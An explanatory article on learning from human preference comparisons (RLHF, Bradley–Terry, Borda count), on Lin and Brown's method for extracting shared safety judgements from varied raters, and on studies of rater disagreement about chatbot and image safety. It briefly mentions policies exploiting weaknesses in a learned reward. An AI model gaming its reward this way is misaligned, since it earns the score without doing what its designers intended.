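# Learning shared safety principles from the preferences of a varied crowd

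## How does a machine learn from the comparisons of many people?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's choices between pairs of behaviours. Engineers use it when they cannot write down what they want but people can recognise it, such as a good summary or a robot that moves correctly. ChatGPT made the method widely known, and developers still use it to train chatbots. The choices usually come from a crowd of people who want somewhat different things, though many of them may avoid the same dangers. Researchers have begun to ask whether a system can separate these shared concerns from individual taste and apply them to tasks the crowd never judged. The answer depends on how the choices become a training signal.

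### From choices to behaviour

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system (the "agent") acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its policy, the rule by which it chooses actions, to collect more reward over time. A programmer supplies the reward function, which is easy for a game with a score but hard for most other tasks. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, gave the example of a robot that should scramble an egg. The reward would have to be computed from the robot's sensor readings, and a rough approximation often produces behaviour that earns the reward without doing what the designer wanted. Christiano and colleagues instead used a reward function fitted to human judgements.

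Their training loop starts with an agent that plays an Atari game or moves a simulated robot. The software selects pairs of clips of the agent, each one to two seconds long. A contractor who has read one or two sentences about the task watches both clips and marks the better one, which creates a preference label. Contractors may also mark the clips as equal or as impossible to compare, and the software discards pairs that can't be compared. The software then fits a reward model, a neural network that scores behaviour, to the labels, so that the clips people chose tend to score higher than the clips they rejected. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains the agent's policy to maximise these scores. The updated agent produces new clips, contractors label some of them, and the cycle repeats.

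This takes little human time. Contractors averaged three to five seconds per comparison and judged less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. About an hour of labelling was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip, for which nobody had a reward function. But people had to keep labelling during training, because fresh feedback prevented the policy from exploiting weaknesses in the fitted reward.

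The same steps work for text. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) started from GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained to predict the next piece of text, and hired 40 contractors who had passed a screening test. The contractors first wrote example answers, and the team fine-tuned the model on them. The contractors then ranked several machine-written answers to the same prompt. The team fitted a reward model to these rankings and used reinforcement learning to train the fine-tuned model to score well on it. Evaluators preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

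Ouyang and colleagues specified that their trained model followed the wishes of a particular group, mostly their contractors and researchers, rather than "human values" in any broader sense. In a preliminary test, contractors who had supplied no training data liked the trained model's answers about as much as the original labellers did. The team left the question of how such models behave where people disagree to further work.

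RLHF has since become one of several training stages. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) places it between instruction tuning, which teaches a model to answer questions, and reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. RLHF is now used mainly for style and other preferences that are hard to quantify, though safety was an early and popular use.

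For both robots and chatbots, people compare trajectories. A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions, such as where a robot was and what it did at each step. For a chatbot, it is usually a single answer.

### The Bradley–Terry model

A preference label holds very little information. It identifies the better of two options and leaves out how much better it was. To get from labels to scores one needs an assumption about how scores give rise to choices, and the usual one comes from a 1952 paper by Bradley and Terry. If option A has the score $u(A)$ and option B the score $u(B)$, the chance that a person prefers A is

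$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{u(A)}}{e^{u(A)} + e^{u(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u(A) - u(B))}}.$$

Suppose A scores 3 and B scores 2. The difference is 1, so the predicted chance that the person picks A is $1/(1 + e^{-1})$, or about 73%. Equal scores give 50%, a difference of 2 gives 88%, and a difference of 5 gives more than 99%. Adding 100 to every score would not change any prediction, because only the difference matters. Christiano and colleagues compare this with Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings is used to estimate the chance that one beats the other. For a trajectory, the score is normally the sum of the rewards at each step.

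To fit a reward model, the software applies the formula in reverse, looking for scores that make the labels people gave as probable as possible. In Lambert's form, each label contributes a loss of $-\log P$, where $P$ is the probability that the current scores assign to the person's choice. If the chosen answer leads by 1 point, the loss is 0.31. If it trails by 1 point, the loss is 1.31, and training pushes the two scores toward the opposite order. With many labels on the same pair, training settles on the gap at which the predicted share of votes matches the observed share, so 73 votes out of 100 for A give a gap of almost exactly 1.

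The formula slightly overstates people's reliability when one option is far better, since it implies that they then make almost no mistakes. Christiano and colleagues found it useful to also assume a 10% chance that the person answers at random, however large the gap between the options.

### What the reward model does not receive

Those 73 votes could have come from one person who leans towards A but wavers, or from 100 people, 73 of whom are certain that A is better and 27 just as certain that B is. The fitted gap is the same in both cases. Standard RLHF assumes the first case, with one underlying judgement and noise around it. *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (Li, Lipton and Leqi, 2024) states this assumption explicitly as "preference uniformity", meaning that the probability of preferring one answer to another is the same for every user.

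*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) defines hidden context as any information that affects the labels but does not reach the reward model. The obvious example is the rater's identity, because developers usually pool the labels anonymously. The day of the week is another, since a rater's preferences might vary with it. Developers may also merge labels that people gave under different instructions, which makes the instruction behind each label hidden context. One public dataset from Anthropic, for example, contains both comparisons for helpfulness and comparisons for harmlessness. Momentary lapses of judgement also fit the definition.

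The score of an option $a$ can be written as $u(a, z)$, where $z$ is the hidden context, but the reward model's score depends only on $a$. Siththaranjan and colleagues argue that this is normal in preference learning, and they prove that a single reward model then combines the different contexts using a voting rule called the Borda count.

Crowd preference data here means preference labels from many people whose goals or values may differ. Pooling all the labels anonymously loses each person's pattern of choices. The central work on shared safety instead groups the labels by rater, so each set is known to come from one person, although that person's identity and goals remain unknown.

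### Different goals, one hazard

That work is Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, from the University of Utah. Its starting point is that the raters' differences have a structure. A rater with hidden context $z$, judging an action $a$ in a state $s$, has the reward

$$r(s, a, z) = r_{\text{user}}(s, a, z) + r_{\text{share}}(s, a).$$

The first term is the user-specific component. It varies from rater to rater and stands for goals and tastes. The second is the shared component, which contains no $z$ because it is the same for everybody. Lin and Brown take safety as the thing the raters share and give it a simple form: $r_{\text{share}}$ is $-K$, a large penalty, whenever the state and action together belong to a set of unsafe ones, and zero otherwise. (They acknowledge that one could divide the same total reward in other ways.)

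One of their test environments makes a good running example. In it, a simulated robot, represented by a ball, moves around a square map. The program places six hazardous regions at random at the start of each episode. There are four kinds of rater, one for each corner of the map. A rater's goal term gives 1 point for every step the robot spends close to that rater's corner, and every rater deducts 10 points for every step it spends too close to a hazard. The reward model receives a state that includes the robot's position but not the target, so each rater's corner is hidden context in the strict sense.

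Three invented clips show what kind of labels this produces.

| Clip | What the robot does | Total for a north-east rater | Total for a south-west rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 steps at the north-east corner, no hazard | 5 | 0 |
| B | 5 steps at the south-west corner, no hazard | 0 | 5 |
| C | 8 steps at the north-east corner, 1 step in a hazard | −2 | −10 |

The two raters disagree about A and B. Both put C last, even though C advances the north-east rater's own goal more than any other clip does. By the Bradley–Terry formula, she prefers A to C with 99.9% probability and B to C with 88% probability.

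The raters' agreement depends on the size of $K$. With a penalty of 2 instead of 10, clip C would be worth 6 points to the north-east rater, and she would choose it over the safe clip A. Lin and Brown want $K$ large enough to rule out unsafe actions, ideally infinite, but they set it to 10 in the experiments because a larger penalty hampered the agent's exploration. Even in theory, a penalty of 10 does not guarantee agreement. Clips in this environment last 16 steps, and one with 12 steps at the north-east corner and a single step in a hazard would total 2 points for the north-east rater, more than the 0 points she gives to the safe clip B.

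A program computed the labels from the reward functions, with no human annotators, so the shared component is there by construction. Lin and Brown say it is an open question whether the same structure emerges from real annotators, who may be noisier and less consistent.

### Carrying the judgement over to a new task

The raters in the example only say which of two clips is better. They don't label hazards or give their reasons. When a north-east rater picks A over C, her label alone doesn't show whether she is avoiding the hazard or dislikes something else about the route. The south-west rater's label is stronger evidence that C is hazardous, since he has no stake in the north-east corner and still rejects C. A crowd with varied goals can therefore be more informative about safety than a crowd with one goal, because raters with different goals still avoid the same hazard. Lin and Brown illustrate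 the idea in their conference slides with three users who head for different flags and a red zone that none of them wants crossed.

Now somebody wants the robot to go to a new spot, say the middle of the map, and writes a reward that gives 1 point for each step near the middle. This reward describes the task correctly but omits hazards, so it does not train a policy to steer around them. In this environment, policies that Lin and Brown trained on such rewards alone had an average safety cost (the running total of safety violations) of 2.2, compared with 0.1 for a method that had access to the true penalty.

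Lin and Brown are concerned with tasks where the hazards can't simply be added to the reward, as they could be in a toy world. A designer can easily reward a self-driving car for reaching its destination, but a sensible safety margin or a ban on aggressive driving is hard to put into a formula, and designers leave such things out unintentionally. They could collect new labels for each task, but reusing existing labels would save money if those labels already contain the judgement. The goal is to find the policy with the highest expected total of $r_{\text{new}} + r_{\text{share}}$, the new task's reward plus the shared component, summed over all the steps of a trajectory. But nobody has $r_{\text{share}}$ separately, because it exists only in the labels, mixed with each person's preferred corner. In the robot example, a list of dangerous places would not help either, because the hazards move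 between episodes, so the policy needs the general rule of keeping away from them. The plan also assumes that the new task has the same dangers as the old ones, which Lin and Brown concede may not always be true.

Lin and Brown presented this problem at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026. They claimed that, to their knowledge, they were the first to study shared objectives in crowd preferences and to use shared safety objectives to guide learning on new tasks. The claim looks fair if read narrowly, but the observation behind it is older. Li and colleagues had noted in 2024 that people may share criteria such as truthfulness and harmlessness while disagreeing about length or writing style, and that the uniformity assumption may be reasonable for finding those common criteria. But they were interested in the differences, and built language models that adapt to each user.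 The most closely related paper that Lin and Brown cite is *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, published by Kim and colleagues in 2023, which is part of a line of research on inferring constraints from examples of people doing a task. According to Lin and Brown, such methods need to know the task reward behind the demonstrations, which a crowd's preference labels don't provide.

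## Do people who want different things agree on what is unsafe?

Lin and Brown programmed their simulated raters to avoid the same hazards. In studies where many real people rated the safety of the same items, they agreed only in part. People in different countries broadly agree on which kinds of harm are the worst, but they agree much less about particular chatbot replies and images, especially borderline ones. Country, age, gender and ethnicity explain only a small part of the disagreement.

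Few datasets can test this question, because it requires asking many people about the safety of the same items. Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, searched 1,062 candidate records and found eight safety datasets that reported both the demographics and the countries of their raters. One of these, PRISM, has about 1,300 raters from many countries, but each rated only their own chatbot conversations, so nobody can measure how far they agree. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduced Community Alignment, a dataset in which 2,582 prompts have at least ten annotators each, but these annotators chose the answers they preferred rather than judging which were safe.

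### Agreement beyond chance

The share of items on which raters agree can be misleading, because raters can agree by chance. If two raters independently label 90% of items safe at random, both will say "safe" on about 81% of items (0.9 × 0.9) and "unsafe" on about 1% (0.1 × 0.1), for a total agreement of about 82%.

Chance-corrected statistics remove this luck. The basic form is

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

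where $p_o$ is the observed share of agreement and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. The two inattentive raters score zero. If they agreed on 91% of items instead, they would score (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.5, which is half of the possible improvement over luck. Perfect agreement scores 1.

The score depends on both the raters and the mix of items. If both raters called half of the items safe, chance agreement would be only 50%, and the same 91% agreement would give a score of 0.82. Cohen's kappa applies the formula to two raters, while Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha extend the idea to larger groups. Krippendorff's alpha can also handle graded scales, where a disagreement between "not harmful" and "slightly harmful" should count for less than one between the two ends of the scale.

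### Conversations and images

Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, had people judge conversations in which users tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. In the more balanced of the dataset's two parts, 123 raters in the United States each judged all 350 conversations, whereas a conversation typically gets three to five raters. The raters answered 16 questions about the chatbot's last reply, covering harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, politics and breaches of policy. A single "yes" made the rater's overall verdict "unsafe". After the team removed 19 raters for poor work, just over 60% of the verdicts were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure".

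Aroyo and colleagues also had a label from a trust and safety expert for each conversation. The crowd's majority vote differed from the expert's label in 34% of conversations. In 30%, the expert said "unsafe" and the crowd said "safe", and in 4% it was the reverse. The broad definition of "unsafe" may explain part of this gap. A chatbot that promoted a brand or a celebrity could count as unsafe under the policy questions, and an expert who writes rating guidelines is more likely to notice that than someone who is looking for danger.

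*Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study for images. Its dataset, DIVE, has 1,000 pairs of a text prompt and the image an AI system generated from it. The 637 raters lived in the United States or the United Kingdom and were split almost evenly among 30 combinations of gender, age group and ethnicity. Each pair received about 32 ratings. Raters used a five-point scale to score how harmful they personally found the image and how harmful they thought other people would find it. Overall chance-corrected agreement was 0.24.

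That is low, but Rastogi and colleagues chose the images for their potential to divide people, so it doesn't estimate how far people agree about safety in general. Each pair already had six judgements, one from the person who had submitted it as unsafe and five from raters with training in safety policy. The team prioritised pairs on which these six were evenly split. All six had said "unsafe" for 44% of the pairs in the original collection, but for only 5.5% of those in DIVE. The dataset therefore leaves out most of the clearly unsafe cases, where agreement would be easiest to find.

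### Severe harms and borderline cases

Jiang, Scheuerman and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding international perceptions of the severity of harmful content online*, surveyed 1,696 Facebook users in Brazil, Egypt, India, Indonesia, the Philippines, Turkey, the United States and Vietnam. The survey covered 66 types of harmful social media content, across the full range from trivial to grave. Each participant rated a random half of them, so each type received about 100 ratings per country. Participants said how much they would fine the person who posted the content and how much Facebook should spend to remove it immediately. The researchers put the amounts on a common scale and ranked the 66 types for each country.

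The correlations between countries' severity rankings ranged from 0.63 to 0.89, where 1 means the same order. Countries agreed most about the types at the top and bottom of the overall ranking and least about those in the middle. Harm to vulnerable groups such as children tended to rank as most severe, and clickbait ranked last or second to last in every country. Opinions on the sale of marijuana varied the most.

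This pattern is partly arithmetic. A type of content can only rank near the top overall if most countries put it there, so its ranks can't vary much. But if the countries had nothing in common, hardly any type would reach either end, so the agreement at the extremes is real. However, this agreement is between national averages, and two individuals would agree less.

Some grave harms were also exceptions. The sexualisation of minors ranked 45 places higher in one country than in another, and the gap for graphic violence showing child abuse was 35 places. For 18 of the 66 types, the gap was at least half the length of the list.

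People may agree that something is bad and still disagree about how bad it is. When Saakyan and colleagues reanalysed this survey with the cut-off they used for other datasets, all 66 types counted as unsafe, and differences between cultures appeared only after they raised the cut-off. The survey gave participants short descriptions of plainly objectionable posts, such as one that compares people from a certain country to insects, but someone rating a real chatbot conversation first has to decide whether it contains anything like that.

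In actual conversations, severity affects raters' judgments less than one might hope, and raters are far from unanimous even about "extreme" conversations. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) analysed both parts of DICES, 1,340 conversations in all, and found that raters of every ethnic group were more likely to say "unsafe" when researchers had graded a conversation as more harmful. Severity had the largest effect on Indigenous raters, whose estimated chance of saying "unsafe" rose from 20% for benign conversations to 53% for extreme ones, though this estimate rests on ten people. For White raters, the rise was only 11 percentage points.

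Disagreement also depends on the kind of harm. *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (2024) reports less disagreement about sexual and violent images than about images that reflect social biases, which the diverse raters flagged and the experts rated as safe. This is mildly encouraging for physical hazards like those in Lin and Brown's map, since a collision is more like violence than a stereotype is. But none of these studies asked people to judge the movements of a robot or a car.

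### Country, age, gender and ethnicity

In one DICES conversation, a user proposes looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully replies that it will be there when the user returns. Homan and colleagues report that 61 of 104 raters called this unsafe, 35 called it safe and the rest were unsure. Two of these raters picked at random would give the same verdict 46% of the time. Two verdicts drawn at random from all 350 conversations would match about 47% of the time, so the raters agreed on this conversation no more than chance would predict.

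The average combines groups that disagreed: 70% of the Black raters said "unsafe", but only 36% of the White raters did. Homan and colleagues suggest that the history of racist violence against Black Americans explains the difference. They picked this conversation as an illustration, and with 23 Black and 25 White raters, a few gaps of this size would appear by chance among hundreds of conversations. Across the whole dataset, ethnicity made little difference on its own but mattered in combination with other traits: South Asian women were more likely than White raters to call a conversation unsafe, and East Asian women were less likely. Homan and colleagues contradict themselves on age, saying in one place that older raters gave fewer "safe" verdicts and in another that younger raters gave more "unsafe" ones.

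Rastogi and colleagues measured the gaps between groups in DIVE as the probability that a rater from one group gives a higher harm score than a rater from another, where 0.5 means no difference.

| Comparison | Harm to oneself | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Women score higher than men | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Black raters score higher than White raters | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Raters aged 18–27 score higher than those aged 44 and over | 0.503 | 0.502 |

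All six gaps are statistically significant, but the age differences are too small to matter in practice. The gaps shrink when people estimate what others would find harmful. Groups may therefore differ more in how an image affects them than in their beliefs about what hurts people in general.

In DIVE, people mostly agreed little more with members of their own demographic group than with outsiders, which suggests that most groups don't have their own shared standards of safety. Agreement among women was 0.25, and agreement between women and men was 0.24. Black raters aged 18 to 27 were the most cohesive group in the comparison by age and ethnicity, but their agreement was only 0.33 among themselves, against 0.24 with everyone else.

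Saakyan and colleagues found a similar result across countries. They used answers to the World Values Survey to group countries into cultural zones, then measured how much of the variation between raters the zones explained. Knowing a rater's zone modestly improved predictions in six of the eight datasets, even after they accounted for age, gender and, where available, ethnicity. Zones alone explained about 5% of the variation between raters on average, about the same as demographics alone.

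Other traits might explain more of the differences in ratings. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (2025) describes a collection of 107,620 comments in which religious leaning, age and sexuality had the most significant effects on toxicity ratings. Much of this evidence also comes from overlapping teams, since Lora Aroyo of Google co-wrote DICES, DIVE and the analyses by Homan and Saakyan. Still, if groups explain so little, a system meant to model differences between people should use each person's labels, as Lin and Brown do, rather than assume that everyone in a group has the same view.

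### What a majority vote discards

Developers usually need one label per item, and they commonly choose it by majority vote. Three raters who all say "safe" then produce the same label as three who split two to one in favor of "safe", so the final label doesn't record the disagreement.

The choice of raters can decide whether a conversation is labeled unsafe. If a developer drew five White raters at random from people who judge the lynching conversation as the DICES raters did, a majority of the panel would call it unsafe about 25% of the time. With five Black raters, a majority would do so about 84% of the time.

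Rastogi and colleagues ran a simulation on DIVE. They repeatedly drew five ratings from one group and five from everybody else, averaged each set, and looked for images that the group would usually flag and the others would usually pass. Of the 450 images in the bias category, South Asian, Latinx and Black raters each flagged 24 to 28 (about 6%) that raters outside their group passed. In each category of harm, women flagged 9 to 14 images that men passed, and they also flagged most of what men flagged.

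Saakyan and colleagues searched the international data for items that only one part of the world would call unsafe. They divided countries into four groups by whether their values are more traditional or more secular, and whether their people emphasize survival or self-expression more. For each item and group, they estimated the probability that a majority of the group considers the item unsafe. An item counts as culturally sensitive if it is more likely than not that exactly one group has such a majority. One example is an angry comment about the Roman Catholic Church. All five raters from the traditional, self-expressive countries marked it as harmful, but none of the eight from the secular, self-expressive countries did.

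Roughly 10% of items met this definition in most of the datasets. That figure is generous, because on graded scales any rating above "completely safe" generally counted as unsafe. When the required probability was raised to 70%, the share fell to about 3%. In the American and Indian part of DICES, 107 of the 130 sensitive items were considered unsafe only by raters from the traditional, survival-oriented group. A developer who hired raters only in the United States would have labelled these items safe.

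Models trained on majority labels may also become overconfident on precisely the cases that divide annotators. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) reports this problem in models that distinguish hateful posts from merely offensive ones. It suggests that RLHF reward models have the same problem, but only as a hypothesis, because its evidence covers a single dataset and one family of models. More sophisticated ways of combining labels may not be enough either. In *There are no solutions, only trade-offs*, Yang, Gallé and Goldfarb-Tarrant compared aggregation methods on safety labels from diverse annotators. The methods did not remove the contradictions among the labels, and they erased differences between people with different combinations of traits.

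### Carelessness, unclear questions and strictness

Some of this disagreement could come from bad work. Aroyo and colleagues removed 15% of their raters for reasons such as working suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. They concede that they can't fully separate sincere differences of belief from rater error, poor task design and low-quality items. The problem is worse with only three annotators per post, as in the hate speech data, because a two-to-one split may only mean that one person misread the post.

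Carelessness would have to be very common to explain an agreement value like 0.24. If half of all items were truly unsafe, attentive raters all agreed on which half, and raters made independent mistakes, each rater would have to get about one item in four wrong to produce that value. The DIVE raters also saw five harmless images as attention checks, such as a photo of a dog, and Rastogi and colleagues excluded raters they judged unreliable from the main results. These checks catch people who click at random, but not people who misunderstand a subtle image, so error may still play a part. Random mistakes would not, though, make Black raters score images as more harmful than White raters do.

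Removing unreliable raters can also remove sincere people with unusual views, which makes agreement look higher than it was. Homan and colleagues treated an unusually high rate of disagreement with other raters as one sign of unreliability, and Rastogi and colleagues flagged people who chose "not harmful" very often. Both teams inspected the flagged raters by hand before excluding anyone, but the risk remains. *The Consensus Trap* (2026) makes this objection to agreement statistics in general, because a project can raise its score by dropping the annotators who dissent.

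Unclear questions explain part of the disagreement better than laziness does. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) used language models as annotators on BeaverTails, a dataset with safety labels, and any two of them gave conflicting labels on 10–20% of the items (not corrected for chance). Laziness can't explain conflicts between models, so they probably arise from ambiguous cases or from different readings of what "unsafe" covers. One remedy is to split the question, as *Pluralis v0.1* (2026) does. This benchmark, with annotators in several Asian countries, asks for separate judgements on safety and cultural appropriateness, so that raters can report that something is offensive without calling it unsafe.

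Better instructions won't remove all disagreement about safety, because professionals disagree as well. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) examined how experts judge the safety of AI in mental health and traced their disagreement to different professional frameworks and norms.

There is also a type of disagreement that matters less for learning from comparisons. Suppose one rater gives every image exactly one point more than another rater does. Their scores never match, but they would pick the same image as the safer one in every pair. The basic model that Saakyan and colleagues fitted to graded ratings has a term for this:

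$$H_{ij} = \beta_0 + u_i + v_j + \epsilon_{ij}.$$

Here $H_{ij}$ is the rating that rater $i$ gives to item $j$, $\beta_0$ is the overall average, $u_i$ is how strict the rater is, $v_j$ is how harmful the item seems to people in general, and $\epsilon_{ij}$ is the remainder. When one person compares two items, $u_i$ cancels out, just as adding 100 to every score leaves the Bradley–Terry probabilities unchanged. The 5% that cultural zones explain is a share of the variation in $u_i$, so it describes how strict people are, not how they would order two items. Strictness may also explain some of the culturally sensitive items, if raters in one part of the world have a lower threshold for everything.

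Direct safety ratings therefore somewhat understate how much people would agree in the comparisons used for preference learning. Disagreement is harder to resolve when people see a particular item differently, which is the last term of the equation. The lynching conversation looks like one of these cases, because Black and White raters in DICES did not differ much in general. If a developer paired it with a mildly rude reply, many Black raters might choose the rude reply as safer while many White raters chose the other, and adjusting for strictness would not reconcile them.

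## What does a single reward model learn from people who disagree?

Most developers fit one reward model to all raters' labels, so the model puts options in a single order even when raters disagree about them. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, under ideal conditions, the model ranks options by the average share of comparisons they win. This rule preserves every judgement that all raters share, so if everyone puts safety first, safe behaviour scores higher than unsafe behaviour. But it also carries over raters' personal tastes, usually in favour of the largest group. When the data or the reward model fall short of the ideal, the model can reverse even a unanimous judgement.

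### Ranking by average wins

The Borda count is an old voting rule in which a candidate earns points for every rival that a voter ranks lower. Siththaranjan and colleagues define it for a set $\mathcal{A}$ of options as

$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} p(a,b),$$

where $p(a,b)$ is the share of raters who prefer $a$ to $b$. The sum includes $a$ itself, which counts as half a win. Their theorem states that Bradley–Terry fitting gives $a$ a higher score than $b$ if and only if $a$ has the higher Borda count.

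The theorem assumes unlimited labels, an equal chance for every pair to appear, and a reward model that can score each option independently of the others. It also allows a small penalty on large scores, because a best fit may not exist without one. If everybody prefers $a$ to $b$, widening the gap between the two scores always fits the labels slightly better, so the gap would grow without limit.

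The proof is easiest to follow as a chess tournament in which everyone plays everyone. Once the software has found the best ratings, each player's predicted number of wins equals the actual number, apart from a small correction for the penalty. Otherwise, raising or lowering that player's rating would improve the fit. Any two players face the same opponents, apart from each other, so the one with the higher rating also has more predicted wins. Ranking the players by rating therefore gives the same order as ranking them by actual wins, which is the Borda order.

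Siththaranjan and colleagues checked this in a small simulation with options numbered from 0 to 1. An option below 0.8 was always worth its number, while an option above 0.8 was worth either double its number or nothing, depending on a coin flip hidden from the reward model. These risky options were worth the most on average, but they lost half of their comparisons with ordinary options. The learned scores closely followed the Borda count and differed from the average worth.

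Suppose a robot can go to destination A or destination B, and can reach either one safely or through a hazard. Sixty percent of raters want it to go to A and 40% want it to go to B, but all of them care about safety first. From best to worst, the A group ranks the trajectories safe A, safe B, unsafe A, unsafe B, and the B group ranks them safe B, safe A, unsafe B, unsafe A. The table gives the share of raters who prefer each row's trajectory to each column's.

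| | Safe A | Safe B | Unsafe A | Unsafe B | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe A | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 0.775 |
| Safe B | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.725 |
| Unsafe A | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.275 |
| Unsafe B | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.225 |

The reward model learns both the shared judgement about safety and the majority's taste. It scores both safe trajectories far above both unsafe ones, because nobody prefers an unsafe trajectory to a safe one. If the penalty on large scores is weak, it also scores safe A about 0.4 points above safe B, the gap at which the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that 60% of votes go to A.

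A policy that maximises this reward always takes the safe route to A, so the 40% who wanted B get safety but never reach B. If a designer reuses the reward for a new task at B, the new task's own reward has to outweigh a preference for A that has nothing to do with safety.

With limited data, the reward model also learns the shared judgement more reliably than the preferences on which people disagree. If 25 randomly chosen raters compare safe A with safe B, there is about a 15% chance that most of them prefer B. If they compare a safe trajectory with an unsafe one, they all choose the safe one, apart from mistakes.

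### Judgements that everyone shares

Lin and Brown turn this observation into a general result. They call a pair of trajectories consistent if all raters rank the two in the same order. In the robot example, safe B and unsafe A form a consistent pair, while safe A and safe B do not.

If a pair is consistent, meaning that every rater prefers $a$ to $b$, the learned reward also scores $a$ higher. Any rater who prefers $b$ to a third trajectory also prefers $a$ to it, so $a$ wins at least as often as $b$ against every other trajectory, and it wins their direct comparison. Its Borda count is therefore higher, and so is its learned score. Lin and Brown's proof assumes that raters always choose the trajectory they value more, but the conclusion also holds under Bradley–Terry noise, because each rater is still more likely to choose $a$ over any given third trajectory than to choose $b$ over it.

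It remains to show how large the shared penalty $K$ must be for safe and unsafe trajectories to form consistent pairs. Let $L$ be the number of steps in a trajectory and $R$ the largest size, positive or negative, of the user-specific reward in a single step. At worst, the unsafe trajectory earns $+R$ at every step and the safe one earns $-R$ at every step, which puts the unsafe trajectory ahead by $2LR$. It also contains at least one unsafe step, which costs $K$. If

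$$K > 2LR,$$

the penalty outweighs any possible gain, and every rater prefers the safe trajectory. A single reward model fitted to unlimited labels from all of them then scores every safe trajectory above every unsafe one. The same arithmetic also puts a trajectory with one unsafe step above a trajectory with two.

This condition is demanding. On Lin and Brown's map with four corners, clips last 16 steps and a rater's goal is worth at most 1 point per step, so the theorem requires a penalty above 32. Goal rewards on that map are never negative, so a penalty just above 16 would be enough, but Lin and Brown used 10. The required penalty grows with trajectory length, reaching 2,000 for 1,000 steps. In effect, the theorem covers raters who would not accept a single unsafe step for any amount of progress towards their goal.

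Such raters also prefer a robot that never moves to one that does its job well but clips a hazard once. The learned reward ranks the two robots the same way, which is right if the hazard is fatal but overcautious if it only scratches the paint.

### When one group supplies most of the labels

Tastes do not cancel out in the learned reward, and if one group supplies enough of the labels, the reward model ends up with that group's complete ranking. Lin and Brown prove this for a finite set $\mathcal{T}$ of trajectories. It happens when the group's share of the labels, $p(z_k)$, satisfies

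$$p(z_k) > \frac{|\mathcal{T}| - 1}{N_{\min} + |\mathcal{T}|}.$$

$N_{\min}$ is the smallest number of trajectories that the group ranks between the two members of any pair on which the raters disagree.

The formula comes from a worst case. Suppose raters disagree about a pair of trajectories, and the group ranks $N$ others between the two. The trajectory the group prefers beats those $N$ and the other trajectory in the pair, so the group gives it a lead of at least $N + 1$ wins. All the other raters might prefer the other trajectory, and each of them can give it a lead of at most $|\mathcal{T}| - 1$ wins. The group's preference prevails if its lead times its share of the labels is larger than the opposing lead times the remaining share.

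In the robot example there are four trajectories, and the A group ranks nothing between safe A and safe B, so the threshold is $3/4$. But the A group's ranking had already won with 60% of the labels. The $3/4$ threshold assumes the worst case, in which the B group gives safe B a lead of three wins over safe A, but the actual lead is one. Lin and Brown's appendix has a tighter threshold that uses the other groups' actual leads, and in this example it is 0.5, a simple majority.

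The looser threshold has little practical use, because $N_{\min}$ is always zero when there is any disagreement. If the other raters agreed with the group about every pair of neighbours in its ranking, they would agree with the whole ranking. So at least one disputed pair must be neighbours, and the threshold is $1 - 1/|\mathcal{T}|$. With 100 trajectories, a group would need more than 99% of the labels.

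The tighter threshold varies with the rankings, and a simple majority is not always enough to meet it. Suppose we add a third destination, C, also with a safe and an unsafe route, and the 60% now rank the destinations A, B, C while the 40% rank them B, C, A. Safe B has a Borda count of 0.82, ahead of safe A with 0.78 and safe C with 0.65. The minority's favourite comes first because the majority ranks it second, whereas the minority ranks A last. The majority would need more than two thirds of the labels for safe A to come first. Every safe route still ranks above every unsafe one, since no unsafe route has a count above 0.32.

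Lin and Brown also trained reward models on unbalanced data from their simulated raters, with ten times as much data for the dominant preference as for the others. In an environment called Run, the dominant preference was for a target speed of 0 rather than 5, and all raters wanted the robot to avoid certain regions. In HalfCheetah, which simulates a two-legged runner, the dominant preference was for moving forwards rather than backwards, and all raters wanted the runner to keep to a speed limit. In both environments, the trained models scored safe trajectories above unsafe ones, and trajectories that suited the dominant preference above those that suited the minority.

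Lin and Brown interpret the bias as confirmation of their threshold theorem. It confirms the direction of the effect, but the theorem is about a complete takeover, and its stated threshold was probably too high to meet. With two groups, a tenfold imbalance gives the larger one 91% of the labels, which meets the threshold only if there are ten trajectories or fewer.

In these results, a group's influence depends on its share of the labels, which can differ from its share of the people. A rater who labels ten times as many pairs as anyone else has ten times the influence. A developer who knows which labels came from the same person can correct for this by giving each person equal weight. Equal weighting doesn't help groups from which few or no raters were hired. An all-American panel, for example, would still miss the judgements of people outside the United States.

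### Unevenly chosen pairs

The Borda theorem also assumes that every pair appears equally often. Developers rarely ensure this, and the choice of pairs can change the ranking when raters disagree.

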